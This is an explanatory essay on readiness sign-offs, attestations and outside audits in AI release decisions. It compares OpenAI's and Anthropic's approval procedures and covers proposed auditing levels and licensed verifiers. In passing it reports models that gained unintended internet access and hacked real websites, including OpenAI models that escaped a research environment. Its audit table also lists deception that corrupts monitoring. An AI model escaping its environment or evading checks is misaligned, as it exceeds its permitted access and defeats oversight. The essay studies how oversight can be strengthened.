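# Readiness sign-offs and independent verification in decisions to release AI systems

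## What a readiness sign-off says about an AI system

A readiness sign-off, or readiness attestation, is a formal statement by a responsible person or body that an AI system meets the conditions for release. It closes a period of testing and records who made the decision. The person who signs, and the people who act on the signature, often rely on a report, a summary of the report, or a colleague's word that the tests went well, and have not examined the system themselves.

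The system includes the trained model, the tools it can use, the settings it runs under, and safeguards that limit harm from the model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 35*, a standard for agencies that put AI into service, readiness verification covers code, model, data and related components.

Readiness also depends on what the system is ready for. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool for a public school system that estimates children's body measurements from photographs. The team had an early model within two months, then spent more than six more months negotiating access to additional schools. The paper grades such systems as not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot or ready for broader deployment, so under its scheme "ready" is incomplete without saying what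 for.

In risk management, the decision to release is part of risk evaluation, the stage at which an organisation compares the findings of its analysis with criteria it set beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI-specific standards for this work predate today's general-purpose models.

### From test to approval

Several documents usually come between a test and an approval, each shorter than the one before. The table follows an invented case in which a developer wants to know whether its chat assistant refuses dangerous requests.

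| Step | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | On 3 March the assistant refused 194 of 200 dangerous requests, all in English, with web search off | Nothing yet |
| Report | The 3 March version refuses 97% of dangerous requests in English | The sample size; the web search setting |
| Summary | The assistant refuses 97% of dangerous requests | The version, the date, the language |
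| Recommendation | Safeguards are adequate for release | The figure itself |
| Approval | Approved | Any reason for the verdict |

Nobody here writes anything plainly false, and a sensible colleague might make any one of these cuts. But whoever approves the release can't tell from the recommendation that web search was off during the test, which matters a lot if users will have it on.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analyst finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. By the end, this finding has become a statement that the analysis identifies option A as optimal. Hill offers a theory but no measurements, so how often this happens in AI releases is unknown.

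Some data exist on how test results are reported. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI hiring tools, found that 21 of 28 reported results were single figures with no measure of variability, which it treats as a defect in the evidence for risk decisions.

In the invented case, 194 refusals out of 200 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1.4% to 6.4%, and a reader who sees only "97%" cannot work out that range. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that every report explain what its score means and say which sources of uncertainty the testers considered and which they left out.

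Omitting a caveat can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives error rates on conversations that the company chose because earlier models handled them badly, and states that these rates do not represent average traffic. Without that caveat, a reader would overestimate how often the model fails.

A sign-off can leave unclear which version was tested, because a model can keep the same name when its version changes. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model's refusals on an early snapshot, while the company's results come from the final version unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update of 6 August left two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, which the company tells apart by month of release. A sign-off that said only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not identify which of the two had passed.

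Developers publish their tests of a model in a system card, and these cards have grown very long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of a 319-page card, the reviewer admits to saying "okay sure" at some point and skipping things. Summaries are unavoidable, and good ones keep the qualifier next to the verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk from the model itself acting against its developer's intentions) at very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A summary slide could easily leave out that comparison.

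Adding detail to a sign-off does not always make it more useful. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that decision-makers mostly need a simple, usable gist, and that technical scores without context can leave them less sure what to do. Hill likewise does not object to short summaries in themselves, since a one-page brief can keep every condition that matters and a long report can make those conditions hard to find. A reasonable test of a summary, from the essay *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, is whether a reader can still trace the steps from task to result, to threshold, to the judgement about the remaining risk.

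At the last step, someone with authority approves or refuses the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports, for instance, that Amazon's senior leadership reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of a go/no-go decision. For Hill, a signature counts as authorisation only if the person signing has access to information about the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse the release.

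Even a well-founded approval can become outdated. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to specify the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

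### Checks, attestations and assurances

The person deciding whether to release a system may have any of three kinds of evidence. A direct check is an examination of the system in the configuration that users will get. A formal attestation is the sign-off described above, in which someone with a defined responsibility states on the record that the conditions are met. An informal assurance is a colleague's spoken or written statement, outside the formal procedure, that something is done, approved or safe. An example is "Security are happy with it", typed into a chat the evening before launch. The decision-maker can't tell from this message who in security is happy, which version they are happy with, or what they examined.

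In practice, an assurance can become an attestation without anyone looking at the system again, as when a manager reads the chat message and ticks the box for security review. Unverified reliance means acting on either one without evidence that it is true. This often turns out fine, because most colleagues are honest and many systems are ready, which is partly why the habit persists.

A signed attestation can record which deployment it covers and when it expires, as well as who signed it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for software deployment in which an AI agent must collect separate attestations of this kind from the automated test system, the code review and the security scan. The scheme rejects the request if an attestation is missing, out of date or made for a different deployment. These checks enforce the scope and date of each sign-off, but they cannot improve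 the judgement behind it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar limit in a related technique, in which hardware certifies which model ran. The certificate proves that the approved model ran, but not that the model is any good.

So it is useful to ask what an attestation covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to obtain existing attestation reports, then confirm that the reports cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, and that assessments happen at least once a year.

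### How much a signature is worth

A sign-off is evidence that an AI system is ready only to the extent that the signatory would have withheld it if the system were not ready. If the signatory would approve any system, readers can't learn from the sign-off whether a particular system is ready.

Suppose that before anyone signs, the chance that a system is ready is 80%, and that the signatory signs 98% of ready systems and, under deadline pressure, 60% of unready ones. These figures are invented, but Brundage and colleagues do describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off prematurely to meet launch dates. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are ready and the signatory signs 784 of them; 200 are unready and the signatory signs 120. Of the 904 signed systems, 784 are ready, so a signature raises the decision-maker's estimate of the chance that a system is ready from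 80% to about 87%.

Suppose the signature is replaced with a direct check that 95% of ready systems and 10% of unready ones pass. Then 760 ready systems and 20 unready ones pass, so a pass raises the chance of readiness to about 97%. The check fails 40 ready systems, while the signatory rejected only 16. But a pass is still much better evidence of readiness than a signature, because the signatory approved 120 unready systems.

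Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the weakness lies. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if ready ÷ chance of the evidence if unready)

The starting odds that the system is ready are 4 to 1. The signature multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.60, about 1.6, and the direct check multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, which is 9.5. If the signatory signed 100% of ready systems instead of 98%, the probability that a signed system is ready would stay at 87%. Cutting the share of unready systems signed from 60% to 10% would raise it above 97%, about the same as with the direct check. A signatory's record of refusals is therefore more useful to a decision-maker than a strongly worded approval.

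If this signatory declines to sign, the chance that the system is ready falls from 80% to about 17%. Because a refusal is so informative, there is a reason to give assessors a respectable way to decline, as the rating scale in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) does. Its lowest rating is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and if any stage of the system's lifecycle gets that rating, the system gets it overall.

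### Independent and copied signatures

Organisations often respond to a weak signature by asking for more, but the value of the extra signatures depends on whether the signatories judge independently, which the approval form doesn't show. If three signatories of the weak kind judge independently, each signature multiplies the odds of readiness by 1.6, and together they raise the chance of readiness to about 95%. (It would take five to overtake the single direct check.) If the second and third signatories copy the first, their signatures would have appeared whether or not the system was ready, so the chance stays at 87%. If each later signatory copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance is about 91%.

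Sign-offs are independent only if, when the system is unready, one signatory's mistake does not make the next signatory's mistake more likely. Three people who face the same launch date or work from the same summary may not meet this condition, even if they never read each other's verdicts. On shared summaries, *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that in automated evaluation, if a summary has lost a material qualification, evaluating that summary further cannot recover it. Experiments on repeated checking have measured how often second checkers rely on the first.

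The loss of a British military aircraft shows that several organisations can sign off a system without checking it properly. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document arguing that it was safe to operate. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* gives the inquiry's finding that the ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise check its work. The ministry's signature therefore added little independent evidence that the aircraft was safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint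 session, with 40% of the risks not properly closed off or mitigated, including the fatal one.

### Where the disagreement lies

Developers and regulators can make a sign-off more reliable in several ways. Red-team testing is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm before release. It addresses the problem that an unready system can pass its tests because nobody tried hard to break it. For *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI used human experts, external testers and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for ways around its safeguards. An audit trail is a tamper-resistant record of what people tested, changed and approved, and when. It addresses the problem that users may get a different version from the one someone approved. A separate sign-off authority is a person or body outside the product team whose approval is required for release. It addresses deadline pressure, provided that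 it has the power to refuse.

People who accept all this still disagree about whose judgement a release should depend on. Some favour the developer's own sign-off because the people who built the system know it best, can examine all of it and must answer for the result. Others want independent verification by people who did not build the system, do not gain from its release and can report what they find. They want the law to require outside audits and government testing. A third group puts less weight on any judgement made before release, because systems and their uses keep changing, and more on staged roll-out, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a system quickly.

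The three views part on five questions, most of which correspond to a number in the example:

- Does a sign-off lead people to stop checking? If so, later signatures are closer to copies than to independent judgements.
- How much should a colleague's assurance count, when it comes with no record of what the colleague looked at?
- Does it matter who appoints the checker, who pays and who can silence the findings? This bears on the 60% of unready systems that get a signature anyway.
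- What can red-team testing before release establish? A direct check is only as good as its 10%, and for AI systems nobody can simply assume a figure that low.
- Can records show that an approval matches the released system? If they can't, even an excellent check may have examined something else.

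## The case for relying on the developer's own sign-off

People who would leave the release decision to the developer usually argue first that the developer can test versions of a model that outsiders rarely see. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks of severe harm, testers estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by using a variant that almost never refuses a request, at its most powerful settings. Someone testing the public product would run into refusals and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do what was asked.

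Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that the company runs only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August edition, points to an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. An auditor who reviews models only just before launch would never examine it.

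Developers can also act quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework, in a coming model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. But speed is a better argument for letting developers stop a model than for letting them release one, because a rule that required outside approval for releases would leave them just as free to stop.

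A developer that signs off on its own system can also keep in-house any test results that would be dangerous to publish, such as findings about help with biological weapons or ways around safeguards. But keeping these results secret doesn't require excluding every outsider. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report. Any formal outside reviewer agrees to confidentiality and receives a version in which Anthropic has redacted only what it must for legal reasons.

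The developer is also legally responsible for what it releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, names the subsidiaries responsible for compliance in each place. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI's framework covers risks that include single incidents causing more than $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the largest fine. If liability keeps developers careful, most of the pressure must come from lawsuits and lost business.

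Access seems the strongest of these arguments, but a developer can have access without using it. thezvi points out that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 prompted it to review its records. In that incident, OpenAI's models got out of a research environment and hacked a site where developers share AI models. Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools.

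Access also doesn't make the signatory more willing to act on a bad result. In the invented example of the 1,000 systems, the signatory's weakness was approving 60% of the unready ones. Better knowledge would help only if the signatory acted on it. Access is therefore a better reason to rely on the developer's tests than on its sign-off.

There is also some evidence that a developer will withhold sign-off when a model isn't ready. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This counts in the developer's favour, because a sign-off is informative only if it is sometimes refused. But it came after a public incident, and it's hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as strict without one.

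### Procedures that improve with use

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the best-developed argument for letting companies run their own procedures, even rough ones. It starts by comparing AI with older industries. Risk assessment for a nuclear plant deals with a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators generally ask for studies of predefined effects on health. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so the list of possible harms is much longer and vaguer, and many of the most serious concern future systems. AI-assisted weapons production, for example, has no past incidents from which to estimate how often it might happen.

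Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades to develop. Because the wait could be so long, Karnofsky finds proposals to delay AI development until then unappealing, along with proposals to leave it unrestricted in the meantime, and suggests that companies instead adopt "if-then commitments" now. These require certain safeguards to be in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Karnofsky calls them "a sort of minimum viable product", which a company tries out and revises as it finds faults. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, than to complain that the first version lacks rigour.

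Developers have kept making versions of this argument. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in 2025. In August 2026 it explained that it had written the original in 2023 as a guide for planning, well before models approached their present capabilities. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold.

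Anthropic does well on Karnofsky's test of frequency, having published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. But the number of revisions doesn't show whether the rules got better. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious reason, but the change still loosened the commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

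thezvi, who is generally critical, accepts that some loosening has to be possible, because a company that could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one. The same commentary predicts that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will move the threshold or find another way to ignore the result.

Astra was a practical test of this argument. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development if a model had Critical cyber capability, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote stronger security requirements for its research systems. By 18 August some Astra training met them, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. A supporter of iteration would say that this is how the process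 should work, and could accurately point out that the company met a new problem, stopped, wrote better rules and carried on. A sceptic could point out, just as accurately, that the company wrote the requirements, judged that it had met them and stood to gain from resuming.

Karnofsky's argument supports starting early with imperfect procedures, but it doesn't require that only the developer's staff carry them out. It supports relying on the developer's own sign-off only if outside checks would slow revisions to those procedures or lock in the rules too soon.

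### How OpenAI approves a release

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before release, with preset scores that suggest it may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, one of the two main documents in the procedure. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory study.

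A model that reaches the High level, one below Critical, must have sufficient safeguards before release. Staff describe these in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse work from earlier releases. This is sensible engineering, but it means a Safeguards Report can rely partly on tests of a previous model.

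The advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". Company leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A release can go ahead over the group's objection, so the group is not a separate sign-off authority.

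The later *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. This is a step towards the expiring conclusions that Brundage and colleagues want from auditors. In November 2026 OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This is looser than the 2025 wording, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment.

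It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the people who assess these risks. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, belonged to it until September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, saw the change as an attempt to address worries about conflicts of interest. The committee had previously only made recommendations, but it gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

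The committee kept its powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI places the committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, in line with earlier practice. The memorandum also confirms that the committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, committee members must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

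It was less independent of the company's board at first, because Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on that board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a further condition that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

This is a real power to refuse, and it belongs to people outside management. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. It can demand reports, but no rule obliges it to examine a model or to have someone independent do so. It therefore depends on accurate briefings, which is a current concern at a company where people have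 disputed what was and wasn't approved in 2022 and 2023.

### How Anthropic approves a release

Anthropic's main assessment covers the company as a whole. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on all its public models and on the internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. A named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant release decisions.

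For the risk report, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. They have to send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees with oversight powers at Anthropic) only after deciding.

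Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose the same danger anyway. Requiring more signatures here makes sense because a company could use this argument to excuse almost anything its competitors were already doing.

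The February report is an example of such a self-assessment. Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its own models at "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons at low "but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society because it kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. An outside reviewer might well question that last step, because it counts Anthropic's own continued place in the industry as a benefit.

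The report must undergo outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, calls the capability condition a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research has sped up dramatically, probably because of automation. The definition covers only research ability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone build a weapon would not trigger a compulsory review.

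In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review at any time and to veto the choice of reviewers. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review for the August report and should do so next time.

Even in a full outside review, the reviewers would work from documents, and the policy does not provide for them to test the model. They receive the risk report, can ask follow-up questions, and judge whether the reasoning holds up and whether the redactions are fair. They may also publish their criticisms. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust and then have 30 days to comment, so their verdict can arrive after management has approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's. About once a year, it must also commission an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check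 does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

The table sorts the main steps at the two companies by what the people responsible have to look at.

| Step | What they must examine | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: capability tests | The model, often in a low-refusal variant | Optional |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Reports; it can ask for more tests | Optional expert opinion |
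| OpenAI: chief executive | The group's recommendation | None required |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Briefings and reports | None required |
| Anthropic: expert assessment | The models and their safeguards | As the company thinks appropriate |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The risk report and feedback | Usual, but not compulsory |
| Anthropic: board and Trust | The risk report and feedback | The Trust can request a review |

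At both companies, only the people who run the tests must examine the model, and everyone with the power to refuse a release can work entirely from documents. The best argument for the developer's sign-off is its superior access, but the testers are the ones who have that access. The people who sign benefit from it only to the extent that the reports convey what the testers learned.

### Google DeepMind and the December 2025 ratings

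Google DeepMind called its first Frontier Safety Framework "exploratory" when it published it in 2024, and Karnofsky cites it as an example of early release and iteration. The framework lists the capabilities the company intends to test its models for and the stronger mitigations it could require depending on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts Google DeepMind among the developers with both capability thresholds and measures to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

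In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to score the frameworks of twelve developers, including all three of these, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The researchers found few mechanisms for independent oversight. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned a related role. The remaining eight, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, received no credit on that criterion. For most of the companies, it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto over steps such as pausing development.

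These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new governance documents. The criteria also come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Karnofsky argues that AI developers can't yet meet the standards of mature industries.

That defence works better for some low scores than for others. Nobody knows how to put a reliable number on the chance that a future model helps someone build a weapon, so weak risk analysis is understandable. But a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without new science. Governance is also where the typical company fell furthest behind its peers, with a median score of 20% against 75% for the best practices combined. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries while methods of risk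 analysis develop.

### Why outside review remains optional

Developers cite practical limits to explain why outside review stays mostly optional. OpenAI commits to independent evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". For outside stress-testing of safeguards, it adds the condition that high-quality testing be available. Anthropic writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing risk reports and that it is treating such review as an experiment.

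This argument has some merit. If few people can do independent reviews, requiring one before every release would either delay releases or push developers towards reviewers who sign without looking closely, and whose signatures add very little. A developer that can choose when to bring in outside reviewers can save them for the models it is most worried about.

The weakness is that the developer usually decides which models get an independent review. If its own tests miss a danger, it has no particular reason to ask for one, though that is when a review would be most useful. Anthropic's Trust can avoid this problem by requesting a review itself, and OpenAI's board committee could presumably require one as a condition of release. But unless they requested reviews routinely, both would have to suspect a problem from documents the company gave them.

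Anthropic doesn't defend self-approval as a permanent arrangement. In the same policy, it writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers, decided which of them must make a case that their systems are safe, and judged whether each case was good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this in the shorter run through voluntary schemes.

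## The case for required outside audits and government testing

Supporters of mandatory outside checks argue that a developer's statements about its own system should not count until someone with no stake in the release has confirmed them. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why internal tests tend to fall short. First, a developer's staff may not foresee every risk to people outside the company, and close-knit teams can come to treat failure as unthinkable. Second, the company has to decide when its own product is too dangerous to sell. The first problem would remain even if every developer were scrupulous, so the case for outside checks doesn't depend on anyone lying.

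They don't think publishing more information would solve either problem. Some details, such as how an attacker might misuse a model, should stay confidential, and others mean little without expert interpretation. They propose audits like those of company accounts, in which outsiders see the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety issues before release, which developers then fixed. But the developers took part willingly, so the cases are weaker evidence of what a compulsory test would find at a reluctant company.

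*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must conduct clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. Because the companies run the trials themselves, the comparison supports outside rules and an outside verdict, but it doesn't show that outsiders must do all the testing.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verification and evaluation, both of which need deep, secure access to non-public information. In verification, auditors check specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. In evaluation, they measure a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

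The proposal is most distinctive in saying that auditors should judge the company as a whole. The paper uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about its overall risk. A developer runs many models at once, so an auditor could check the flagship product thoroughly and miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. Someone might switch on web search or loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps. And a company may protect its public product well but guard the model's weights badly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

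Auditors would therefore also examine computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can reveal undisclosed training runs. Knowing who wrote a document, and what incentives they had, helps auditors decide how far to trust it.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would probably get more work if audits became compulsory. This is a reason for some caution about their estimates of cost and feasibility, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

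### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in the system examined | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
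| 2: moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff interviews | Months at least | Conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditors gathered | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Conclusions are highly likely to be true | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers |
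| 4: very high | Level 3 access, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Conclusions hold even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but it depends partly on what the company told the auditors, so a reader who remembers only that the system "passed an outside audit" would overrate it.

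At Level 2, auditors start to rely on their own checks instead of the developer's word. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, look for cherry-picked results and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one that users get. They also read release checklists and interview staff to find out whether people followed the official procedure. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

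At level 3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, and a certification is no longer valid once something important changes. Level 4 is modeled on arms control and could, for instance, help the United States and China check that each was keeping an agreement. It uses several audit teams with no shared dependencies, which addresses the problem of signatories copying one another.

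In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels can catch carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. Catching carelessness is still worthwhile. The Nimrod inquiry, for example, criticised a ministry team for failing to read reports carefully.

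### Licensed verifiers

For audits to be meaningful, someone has to decide who may carry them out. One popular proposal is for governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets specified criteria for safety and trustworthiness. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators have taken up the idea faster than anyone has designed the institution, and they set out how IVOs might work.

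Before testing, the verifier records a plan stating the question, the system version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence it needs. The body that licenses verifiers checks that the requests are proportionate. A company that objects must propose an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the company doesn't provide the evidence, the verifier can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company can't get a better result by withholding evidence.

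The company may then fix problems or dispute the findings. The verifier retests any fixes and checks that they haven't broken anything else. Unresolved problems stay on the record. A verifier without a right to evidence would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase the paper quotes.

Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version of a system in a defined use, never to a developer or product line in general. The same model, they note, might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Brundage and colleagues worry that a good result for one system will make the whole company look safe. Both groups want to avoid stretching a finding too far, but audits of systems and audits of companies serve different purposes. An employer choosing a recruitment tool needs to know how it treats applicants, while a government worried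 about theft needs to know how the company guards its model weights.

Some states have begun to create a market for verifiers. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass their review can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. California's SB 813, passed in September, creates an official designation for verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one. These schemes are too new to show whether licensed verifiers catch problems that developers miss.

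### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order states that its testing scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The scheme therefore gives the government no power to stop a release, whatever the test results.

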